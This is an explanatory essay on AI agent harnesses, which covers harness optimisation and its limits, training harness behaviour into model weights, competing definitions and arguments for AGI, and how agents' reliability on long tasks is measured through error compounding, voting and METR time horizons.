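A better harness helped less on hard tasks than a better model did. On HotpotQA's hard questions, Qwen3-8B solved 70.7% within 128 attempts with its original harness and between 70.7% and 73.2% with the optimised ones. Qwen3-32B, which is four times the size, solved 78.0% with the original harness. These gaps amount to only a few questions, but all 40 harnesses from one search left the smaller model below the larger one on these questions at every number of attempts. When Kim and colleagues ran another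 search focused on hard questions, the smaller model nearly matched the larger one on single attempts (59.3% against 59.5%) but still solved only 73.2% within 128.

Optimising the harness helped more on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone and web applications, because the harness could again improve the agent's actions. Optimised harnesses raised coverage of the hard tasks from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%, about as much as a higher reasoning effort did.

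Someone who gets one answer and acts on it cares about pass@1, so elicitation is a real improvement for them. Coverage matters more when a test suite can pick the one good answer out of many, or when a developer wants to train a model on its own successes, because the model must sometimes succeed to produce any training examples.

Some gains come from fitting the scoring rule rather than from drawing out more of the model's ability. Exact-match scoring gave Qwen3-32B no credit for answering "Marcy Playground was formed first" when the official answer was "Marcy Playground". It also ranked a larger model below a smaller one until Kim and colleagues replaced the scoring rule. A search that optimises for exact match can raise the score just by teaching the agent to give shorter answers.

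Optimised harnesses can also be narrow. Kim and colleagues took the harness from the text-classification tests and used it on three new datasets, where it lowered coverage at 64 attempts by 6 to 11 points. The drop came from a rule in the code, produced by the search, that chose a prompt according to how many labels a dataset had and how long they were. When the labels were short and numerous, the rule chose a prompt that allowed several answers, which suits criminal charges. It chose the same prompt for a dataset of customers' questions to a bank, where each question has exactly one right label. The message "I need a new card and I live in the United States" got two labels, which counted as a wrong answer.

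### Are harnesses temporary?

If training can teach a model to do what the harness now does for it, the gains described above might end up in the model's weights, as some already have. ReAct's prompts needed worked examples to get a model to use a search tool, but models now learn to use tools through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models also learn to work with retained reasoning this way. The shrinking gap on fault repair and the results on ARC-AGI-3 also suggest that models need less help from the harness. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, which stayed minimal, rose from under 1% to over 70% within a year.

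Models can also build missing parts of a harness themselves. In another test, ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox to run code in. Astra wrote a route finder for a maze game with guards, then added modules for combat and moving patrols, and a program that checked its predictions against what happened. A developer could have supplied these tools in the harness, but Astra wrote them itself and needed only the sandbox to run them.

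The most direct evidence comes from *Harness-Zero*, in which Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a four-step method to move a harness's benefits into a model's weights.

1. An automated search produces a specialised harness for each of three kinds of task: spreadsheets, the AppWorld applications, and working out which chemicals react to form a given product.
2. Another agent rewrites that harness as a private guide for a reviewer. A rule that blocked a risky action, for example, becomes a warning to the reviewer.
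3. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempts the training tasks in a minimal harness with one command-line tool. Before each of its actions runs, the reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, either passes it or replaces it with the smallest correction that follows the guide.
4. Ye and colleagues train the small model on the corrected runs, then take away the reviewer and the specialised harness.

In the minimal harness, the small model averaged 23.3%. The specialised harnesses raised that to 41.7%. Versions of the model trained for each kind of task then averaged 44.3% without those harnesses, and used between 27% and 87% fewer input tokens per task. Ye and colleagues also looked for 28 habits that the model had shown only with a specialised harness, such as inspecting a spreadsheet before editing it. On average, the trained model showed these habits in 82% of the tasks where it had previously needed the harness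 to do so.

How much the small model improved depended on the form of its training data. On the chemistry tasks, training on GPT-5.6 Sol's own runs left the small model at 12%, where it had started. Training on GPT-5.6 Sol's runs inside the specialised harness lowered its score to 3%, partly because it kept calling tools that it no longer had. Training on corrections to its own attempts raised its score to 30%.

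That 30% was still below the 38% it reached with the specialised harness, and chemistry was the only area where it still scored higher with the harness. The chemistry harness had supplied knowledge about reactions and a program that checked whether a proposed molecule was valid. In the other two areas, the harness had mostly supplied procedures, which the model could learn through training. The results were similar for GPT-5.6 Sol without any training. When it used the harnesses found for the small model, its score rose by 1 point on spreadsheets and fell by 1.8 points on AppWorld, but rose from 50% to 66% on chemistry.

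Zhang and colleagues think harnesses will persist. They observe that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code rather than removing them as its models improved, and that automated searches still find harness changes that improve results with the strongest models. They also argue that a model can detect a failed action only if the harness passes on the result, so better weights can make errors rarer but can't provide that feedback.

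The argument is right about the channel, but it doesn't show that the harness has to be elaborate, or that its effect on scores will stay large. Astra's rise on ARC-AGI-3 came in a harness that passed on little more than the state of the game and a few notes. Anthropic's recent changes to Claude Code support both sides, since the company kept the tools and subagents but deleted most of the standing instructions. Models seem to be learning in training the procedures that developers used to write into the harness, while developers rebuild the tools and memory around each new model.

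Training can also tie a model more closely to its harness. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment on coding agents in which changing the harness at test time affected performance more than the choice of training method. Training in several harnesses didn't help the agents in an unfamiliar, minimal one. OpenAI's models seem to have had the same problem on ARC-AGI-3, where they did badly without access to their earlier reasoning because they had learned to rely on it. Large AI companies can avoid this mismatch by training the model and building the harness together, which gives them an advantage over anyone who builds a harness for someone else's model.

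Ye and colleagues expect a minimal harness to be enough eventually, but they don't expect it to disappear. However capable the model becomes, a separate program still has to run its tool calls and block any the user hasn't allowed.

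## Why might a language model with tools amount to general intelligence?

A good harness makes a model more reliable and sometimes lets it do things it couldn't do before. Some writers go further and argue that a language model in a good enough harness could be an AGI, or already is one. They don't all define AGI the same way, so part of the dispute is only about the definition.

### What counts as AGI

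Ben Goertzel introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) around 2007 as a contrast to narrow AI, which can do only a small range of tasks, such as playing chess. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* compares the definitions that followed. Most require human-level ability but measure it differently.

One way to judge general intelligence is to compare AI with people across cognitive abilities. In 2023, Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind graded systems by how many tasks they can do and how well. A "competent AGI" on their scale matches the median skilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including planning and judging its own work. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and more than twenty others made this more specific by scoring systems on ten capabilities, with 100% as the human level. GPT-5 scored 57%. It was close to people in knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics,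 but far behind in memory, speed, vision and hearing.

OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *2026: This is AGI*, from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, defines it much more loosely as "the ability to figure things out".

An agent could repair software as well as a good engineer but be unable to oversee a three-week bathroom renovation. It might also learn little from one job that would help with the next.

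| Definition | Does this agent qualify? |
|---|---|
| DeepMind: median skilled person, wide range of non-physical tasks | No, because its range is too narrow |
| Bengio and colleagues: human level on ten capabilities | No, because its memory falls short |
| OpenAI: better than people at most valuable work | No, because most jobs aren't software repair |
| Sequoia: able to figure things out | Yes, at least in software |

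When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were current, Todd himself said that AI hadn't reached AGI on the most prominent definitions. Models were still worse than almost anyone at, for example, managing projects of more than a couple of days, navigating by sight, and dealing with people trying to scam them. The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores during the same year suggests that such lists go out of date quickly.

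Comparisons between language models and people also depend on which tools each may use. One of Todd's readers objected that human ability has no fixed level, since a mathematician can do far more with a pencil than without one, and more again with mathematical software. Similarly, a model that fails a memory test alone may pass with a harness that keeps notes, and Todd expected GPT-5.4 to score better in one for that reason. The fairest comparison is probably between an agent with its tools and a person with a computer and a notebook.

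### If a model could do it, so could an agent

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, give two arguments that AGI could take the form of a language agent. The shorter one has two premises: if AGI is possible, a multimodal language model (one that handles images as well as text) could be an AGI, and a language agent is such a model with a harness added.

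The step from model to agent is sound. A particular harness can make a model worse, but one possible harness, *H*₀, just passes text to the model and back. In the notation of the previous section,

max_H *J*(*M*, *H*) ≥ *J*(*M*, *H*₀)

so the best harness is never worse than none. The weak point is the premise about models, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini support only by observing that many people find it promising. The argument won't move anyone who thinks language models are a dead end. Nor does it give the harness anything to do, since it starts from a model that is already good enough.

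Their other argument gives the harness a real job:

1. An AGI is an agent that can make complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals and pursue them effectively.
2. Language agents can already make such plans, because they reason in language.
3. To pursue them effectively, they need suitable actions, enough memory, and a model that reasons well enough to revise a plan when circumstances change.
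4. Nothing in principle stops them from getting all three.
5. So nothing in principle stops language agents from becoming AGI.

A harness can supply actions and memory, but the reasoning has to come mostly from the model, and most of the disagreement is about whether models can reason well enough. The argument therefore depends on models continuing to improve. A commenter on *Scaffolded LLMs less obvious concerns* doubts that a harness alone could produce AGI but expects AGI to include one, which is about right.

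The list of requirements may also be incomplete. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that language agents may struggle with tasks that take know-how or experimentation, and suggest adding modules that learn narrow skills by reinforcement learning. The ability to improve with practice therefore looks like a fourth requirement. They also consider the worry that an agent whose beliefs are sentences can't reason with degrees of belief, and reply that the model could attach probabilities to its sentences, much as the characters in *Generative Agents* attach importance scores to their memories. A harness could store these probabilities, but it is less clear whether they would be accurate, and Todd lists knowing how confident to be among the things models do badly.

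The conclusion that "nothing in principle" prevents language agents from reaching AGI is modest. It means only that nobody has identified a barrier, and AGI of this kind could still be two years away or fifty.

### Parts that strengthen one another

Seth Herd, who had spent about twenty years studying how the brain directs its own thinking, offered a more positive reason in 2023:

1. Human intelligence comes from several capacities that make one another more effective.
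2. A language model alone resembles one of them, fluent and automatic language use. It lacks executive function, by which people direct and check their own thinking, and episodic memory, by which they recall past events.
3. A harness can add both, along with tools, at least in a crude form.
4. The added capacities will strengthen one another, as they do in people.
5. So agents can become much more capable than the models inside them, and may reach AGI before other kinds of AI.

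In an ordinary chat, the user provides the executive function by setting the goal, judging the answer and deciding what to try next. Auto-GPT moved those jobs into the harness. Herd illustrates how the capacities could help one another with an agent that fails to order a hairbrush. The harness calls the model again to identify which part of the task went wrong. If the checkout failed, the harness retrieves memories of buying things on similar websites. If the agent couldn't find a hairbrush, the harness retrieves memories of finding products under another name. The diagnosis lets the harness retrieve memories that could help the agent fix the problem, rather than anything to do with hairbrushes.

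The mechanism is plausible, but measurements so far don't show the components multiplying each other's gains by much. In the ProgramBench experiment by Hu and colleagues, using all the components together raised scores by less than the sum of the separate gains from file tools and specialised subagents. This isn't a clean test, because some of the other components hurt performance on their own. Still, if the components strongly reinforced each other, the combined gain should have exceeded that sum.

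Herd's division of labour between the model and the additions to it is also less clear now. He wrote that a model alone gets a single pass to make a decision and can't stop to think. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before they act, which puts much of the executive function in the weights. Herd had warned that continued work on large models might eclipse the approach. He also thought the additions were unlikely to take the models of 2023 all the way to AGI.

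Buckner reaches a related view from philosophy in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*. He proposes treating a language model as a model of the human language faculty, one part of a larger mind. He thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the language model is itself intelligent, because a pure model mixes the writing of millions of people and so has no single point of view, and it has no lasting goals or memories of its own.

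Buckner takes his idea of how language would help the other parts from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who studied children talking to themselves. A child learning to tie shoelaces may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears, which keeps the steps in order and attention on the goal. Vygotsky thought this speech gradually turns silent and becomes a tool of adult thought. A language model could do the same for other systems, such as an imagination system that simulates the results of actions. DeepMind built one for Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, that simulated sequences of moves before choosing one.

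Buckner's version is more demanding than Herd's. It combines trained neural networks for perception, memory and imagination, which learn to work together, whereas a typical harness connects a model to text files and a search function. He doubts that longer contexts and better standing prompts do more than work around the underlying problems. Companies that train a model inside its own harness have moved slightly closer to his version, because the training adapts the model to its tools and memory.

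### Computers that run on words

Millidge (2023), in *Scaffolded LLMs natural language computers*, compares agents with computers instead of brains. The parts correspond closely:

| Digital computer | Language agent |
|---|---|
| Processor | Language model |
| Working memory (RAM) | Context window |
| Disk | Notes and files outside the context |
| Drivers for screens and printers | Tools |
| Program | The harness's code for linking calls together |

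A digital computer is general because the same processor can run any program. An agent works the same way, except that its basic operations turn text into text. Millidge therefore concludes that it is a general-purpose computer for tasks that people can describe in a sentence or two but can't specify in code. He estimated that GPT-4 performs roughly one such operation a second, counting 100 tokens of output as one operation, and compared its context window with the memory of a Commodore 64, a home computer of the early 1980s. Meijer, in *Virtual Machinations*, likewise describes language models as neural computers that ordinary users can program.

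The claim of generality has a proof behind it, by Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. It concerns Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite set of states. At each step, the state *q* and the symbol σ under the head determine what to write, which way to move, and which state comes next:

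*f*(*q*, σ) = (σ′, *m*, *q*′), where *m* is −1 for left and +1 for right.

A universal Turing machine can carry out any algorithm that is written on its tape along with the input. According to Schuurmans, a language model alone lacks this ability because it can process only a limited amount of text at a time. If its output is also deterministic, it is formally equivalent to a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape.

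Schuurmans used an external memory as the tape, storing each value under a name. He then had Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model, imitate a known universal machine with 15 states and 2 symbols. The machine's rules for state A are *f*(A, 0) = (0, +1, B) and *f*(A, 1) = (1, +1, A). If the machine is in state A and the head is on a 0, one cycle runs as follows:

1. The harness fetches the prompt for state A. In effect, it sets the result to "write 0, move right, go to B", and then changes it to "write 1, move right, stay in A" if the symbol is 1.
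2. The harness fills in the actual symbol, 0, and sends the prompt to the model.
3. The model outputs the instruction that applies, "write 0, move right, go to B".
4. A simple pattern-matching program reads the output, updates the tape and the position of the head, and makes B's prompt the next one.

The proof is by induction. If the memory matches the Turing machine before a cycle and the model answers correctly, they still match afterwards, so the proof only requires checking every prompt the model could receive. Fifteen states and two symbols give 30 combinations, but one state follows the same rule for both symbols, which leaves 29 prompts. Schuurmans ran all of them with the randomness in the model's output turned off, and every answer was correct. With unlimited memory, this model could therefore carry out any algorithm without any change to its weights.

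In principle, the result refutes the objection that a model with a limited context can perform only a limited class of computations. It doesn't show that an agent can find the right algorithm, because Schuurmans wrote the prompts himself and the model only chose between two lines of text. Someone who wants to cure a disease or run a company has no such program to give the model, and coming up with one is the part that takes intelligence. Universality alone doesn't make a system intelligent, since the 15-state machine is also universal, as is an ordinary laptop with enough memory.

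A model can be computationally universal and still be bad at simple logic. The model Schuurmans used wasn't good even at the small task it was given. Other models failed at it, and the prompts took a lot of engineering. Schuurmans couldn't get reliable answers to conditions of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else", so he used only "if this, do that".

Universality doesn't count in favour of a harness either. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) describes the earlier universality result as weakened by its dependence on external pattern-matching programs, and concludes that universality doesn't require external memory. Memory and tools still have great practical value, as the paper also grants.

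Millidge recognised that a language model's operations are less reliable than a processor's instructions. An instruction has one correct result and almost always produces it, which is why programmers can combine millions of them. A prompt such as "Summarise this document" has many acceptable results, and a model may produce a poor one. Millidge thought elaborate programs would have to wait until the individual operations became more reliable, perhaps with some equivalent of the error-correcting codes that repair flipped bits in hardware. The test suites and critics in current harnesses are a rough version of such error correction.

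### The claim that AGI is already here

By early 2026, some people thought general intelligence had already arrived. Sequoia Capital argues that figuring things out takes knowledge, the ability to reason over it, and the ability to keep trying until something works. The knowledge came from initial training on text, the reasoning came with models that think before they answer, and the persistence has now come with coding agents such as Claude Code. Sequoia concludes that long-running agents are "functionally AGI".

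Sequoia illustrates this with a company founder who asks an agent to find someone to manage relations with software developers. The agent searches job titles, finds them uninformative, and turns to conference talks. It checks the speakers' social media accounts for people who have been posting less and may be restless, then rules out one who has just changed jobs and another who has just raised money. After 31 minutes it drafts an email to the one remaining candidate.

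The story is a good illustration of searching, hitting dead ends and changing course, but it is thin evidence because it ends before anyone learns whether she was a suitable candidate or even wanted to move. Sequoia also says it has no authority to give a technical definition. It is an investor writing for founders, and it stands to make money if they believe its claim.

The conclusion follows if one accepts the definition, but the definition doesn't specify how many kinds of things a system must figure out, or how long it must be able to work on them. The same essay estimates that agents at the time could work reliably for about 30 minutes, and a person with that limit would be unable to do most jobs.

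*AGI is Here*, a forum post from February 2026, uses a somewhat stricter standard. The author lists four things he would have expected of AGI in 2018: thinking, planning, achieving goals, and being flexible enough to attempt most tasks a person can. He thinks it is hard to deny that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 meet the first three. On flexibility, he admits that they can't make a peanut butter sandwich, but he attributes this to their harnesses and expects that a few weeks' work and some advances in robotics would fix it. He calls the result "minimum viable AGI".

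If we attribute every missing ability to the harness, no failure can count against the claim that a language model with tools amounts to general intelligence. Todd answers arguments that blame the harness by saying that some of the gaps look like gaps in the model's own skills, and that if the right harness doesn't exist yet, AGI doesn't exist yet either.

One reader of the forum post also objected that AGI only means something in contrast to narrow AI, so a system doesn't qualify if there is even one computer task that a typical person can do and it can't. That is stricter than most definitions, and would probably rule out many people too. Another reader objected, more usefully, that although Opus 4.6 planned and checked its work impressively when coding, he would bet against it in areas outside code and mathematics, especially abstract ones where feedback is poor. The post's author conceded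 that he wasn't attempting a rigorous argument; he wanted to alarm people into acting.

### What language models may lack

Several prominent researchers think that language models are the wrong foundation, whatever is built around them. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, left Meta to found AMI Labs, which works on an alternative. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his view, as of July 2026, that language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence, and that a child learns more from watching the world than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online.

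LeCun made the case again in Seoul that October. The Chinese outlets 金融界 (*图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型*, 2026) and 凤凰网 (*“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026) reported the talk. He accepts that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams. In his view, predicting the next word works well in programming and mathematics because their sequences are fairly predictable, but most of what happens in the physical world is not predictable in this way. Robots still struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training, and a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. He wants AI built on world models, which predict how the physical surroundings will change after a given action.

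How much this matters again depends on the definition of general intelligence. DeepMind's definition leaves out physical tasks, so a system could meet it and still be unable to load a dishwasher. LeCun's alternative, a world model, could also become one of a language agent's tools, because a harness can call any program. Agents can already build small world models, as GPT-6 Astra did for the maze game in ARC-AGI-3. But a maze on a grid is the kind of predictable setting that LeCun concedes. And if a world model did most of the reasoning about the physical world, he could fairly say that the language model wasn't the foundation.

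Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to how language models learn. They begin by imitating human writing, which teaches them what a person would say. Sutton thinks intelligence comes from pursuing a goal and learning from the consequences of one's own actions. Animals learn this way throughout their lives, but a model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use.

The complaint about imitation is weaker now that developers follow imitation training with reinforcement learning, but the complaint about fixed weights still applies. A reader of *AGI is Here* called continual learning an architectural problem that larger models won't solve, and guessed that a good solution might take six months or six years. Another reader thought agents already have a weak form of it, since they update their own notes and skills and can work in groups with an overseer. Written notes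 can hold facts and procedures well, but they are a poor substitute for practice when a skill is hard to put into words. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also expected language agents to struggle with such skills.

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, had to respond to this success. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the proof at 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. His title mocks the phrase "stochastic parrots", a 2021 label for language models as mere mimics of text.

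Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but denies that it means AGI has arrived. Alpöge guided the work for months, and Marcus thinks an AGI wouldn't have needed that guidance. Marcus also gives much of the credit to Lean, which follows explicit logical rules and isn't a neural network, and to mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people wrote over many years. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over chess champion Garry Kasparov, which relied on special-purpose brute force and led to little else.

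This is a fair argument against language models alone, but it is weaker against language agents, because an agent is by definition a model with other software attached, and Lean is a tool like any other. The Deep Blue comparison doesn't fit well either, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write software and play unfamiliar games.

Marcus has a stronger argument about checking. Lean can definitively check every step of a proof, and he doubts that business, biology or robotics offer anything similar. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who expects the methods to work for anything "you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. Both think reliable tests matter, but they disagree about how much those tests cover. Yudkowsky's example is more worrying,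 because an AI that could improve AI might not need tests for everything else. Ordinary tasks such as negotiating a contract support Marcus, since nobody can run a checker after each sentence and the result may take years to judge.

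## Can agents sustain long and untidy work?

Negotiating a contract can take hundreds of steps, and an agent can go wrong at any of them. Suppose it gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task. It then completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, its chance of finishing falls to one half at about 69 steps and to about 37% at 100 steps. LeCun made a version of this argument against language models in 2023.

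Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task *H* that a model completes with success rate *s*:

*H* ≈ ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Success per step | Longest task at 50% success | Longest task at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

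Raising accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long, even though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps. Long tasks require very low error rates, but that is no reason to think models can't reach them.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step, and permanent. But agents often correct their errors. The coding agent that converted milliseconds the wrong way fixed its mistake on the next try because the tests still failed. If tests catch nine mistakes in ten and the agent then repairs them, a 1% error rate effectively falls to 0.1%, and the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success rises from 69 steps to 693.

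Voting can help even without a test. Suppose the harness asks the model three times at each step and takes the majority answer. With independent errors, and counting any two wrong answers as a wrong majority, the chance of a wrong result is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

so the 50% point moves to about 2,300 steps. But this depends on the three runs making different mistakes. Suppose half of the errors come from steps that the model always gets wrong because it misunderstands something. All three runs fail together on those steps, and the 50% point moves only to about 136.

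Sinha and colleagues tested whether error rates stay constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and almost all the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

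To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the models' earlier answers. Even with a flawless record, accuracy on turn 100 was lower than at the start, so the length of the context was part of the problem. Accuracy fell further as they planted more mistakes in the record. A model becomes more likely to make an error when its context contains its own errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models were no less prone to it.

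Errors of this kind compound faster than the simple formula predicts. However, models that reason before answering weren't affected by their earlier mistakes and could do far more in a single turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed to add even four numbers, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed over 100 steps and GPT-5 over 2,100.

### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to complete a far longer task, the Towers of Hanoi. This puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Leading reasoning models of the time usually succeeded with up to five or six disks,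 but their success rate dropped to zero beyond that.

Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, makes each move a separate job:

1. The harness gives a model the current position and asks for one move.
2. It discards any answer with warning signs such as a malformed format, since a model that gets the format wrong may also have reasoned badly.
3. It keeps asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other.
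4. It records the winning move and passes the new position to the next call.

If the model gives the right answer with probability *p*, and all its errors go to a single wrong alternative, the right answer wins the vote with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

At *p* = 99%, a lead of two votes would leave around a hundred wrong moves in the full puzzle. A lead of three gives a 34% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of four gives 99%. Reaching a lead of four takes only slightly more than four calls per move on average, so the number of calls grows slowly compared with the gain in reliability. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error, using relatively small models that don't reason before answering.

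The puzzle suits this method unusually well. A short description of the position contains all the information needed for the next move, so each call can omit the history. The rules never change, and people already know how to find the best next move. Correct answers to the same step are identical, so a program can count votes. Meyerson and colleagues took the division into steps as given and left open how a system might discover one.

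A contract negotiation has no such list of steps. The next offer depends on what the other side meant by its last one, and two good replies rarely match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having another model judge whether two answers mean the same thing, which would make votes easier to count. But voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. If a model systematically misreads a clause, extra votes make the misreading more likely to win.

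An ordinary program can also solve the puzzle, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiment is good evidence that agents can carry out very long procedures that people have already broken into small, checkable steps. It provides little evidence about tasks where most of the work is figuring out the steps.

### Measuring tasks in human time

Counting steps doesn't work well for ordinary tasks, because there is no agreed definition of a step. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks under timed conditions, and averages the times of their successful attempts. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. Agents then attempt each task several times.

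METR (2026) models an agent's chance of completing a task of length *t* as

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

METR fits two numbers for each agent. The first, *h*, is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its 50% time horizon. The second, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the formula equal to 80% gives

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

With *h* = 12 hours and β = 0.6, for example, the 80% horizon is only about 71 minutes. The March 2026 estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were similar, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for 12 hours.

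*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal is presumably using METR's usual standard of 50% success. For 80% success, the investor and author Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, relies on extrapolations of METR's chart that imply task lengths between six and nine hours for recent OpenAI and Google models.

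These figures are all imprecise. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of those take a person eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR calls measurements above 16 hours on that collection unreliable. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates.

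A handful of tasks can change the result a lot. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to just over seven. In another check, METR counted the model as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell to nine hours, even though this change could only add successes. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which also raised the predicted success rate on very long tasks. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length, while the 80% horizon almost doubled.

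The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

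### Do agents have a half-life?

METR's data can also help test the compounding argument. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate would then halve each time the task got longer by one 50% horizon, just as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life. An agent with a ten-hour horizon would succeed on half of 10-hour tasks, a quarter of 20-hour tasks and an eighth of 30-hour tasks.

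The model fitted METR's early data reasonably well, but Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dropped the constant rate in February 2026. A new analysis had convinced him that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. The revised formula is

*P*(success) = exp(−(λ*t*)^κ)

where λ scales the failure rate and κ sets how it changes over time. At κ = 1 the rate is constant, and below 1 it declines. AI agents have a κ of about 0.6, and people have about 0.37. The table applies the formula to three hypothetical workers with the same ten-hour horizon.

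| Task length | Constant rate | κ = 0.6 (typical AI agent) | κ = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

The agent does better on very long tasks than simple compounding predicts, but worse on short ones. This is a problem for anyone who needs near-perfect results. The longest task the agent can complete with 99% success, its 99% horizon, is almost nine minutes if the failure rate is constant, but about 31 seconds if κ = 0.6. Ord warns that METR's curve fits the data about as well and gives a 99% horizon twenty times longer than his, so nobody really knows how long a task agents can complete that reliably.

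Differences between tasks may account for part of the decline. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had failed at random moments, most tasks of that length would have had mixed results. Averaging over tasks with different failure rates also makes success fall quickly at first and then more slowly, even if each task's rate is constant.

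So the compounding argument is an incomplete account of how agents fail. Agents often meet obstacles that they can't get past however many times they try, and making fewer random slips won't help them there.

### Tidy tasks and paid work

METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. The people METR timed had no background knowledge of the tasks, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. An experienced employee on a familiar project would probably be faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that agents did much worse on messier tasks.

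The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. People judge whether the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. At first, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

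This is strong evidence against the idea that agents improve only where a program can score them. But the best agent still falls short on most projects, and freelance projects are tidier than many jobs because someone has already decided what to make and written it down.

Data from inside AI companies show a larger gap. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If those tasks were like METR's, a model with a horizon of a working week should have done much better. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

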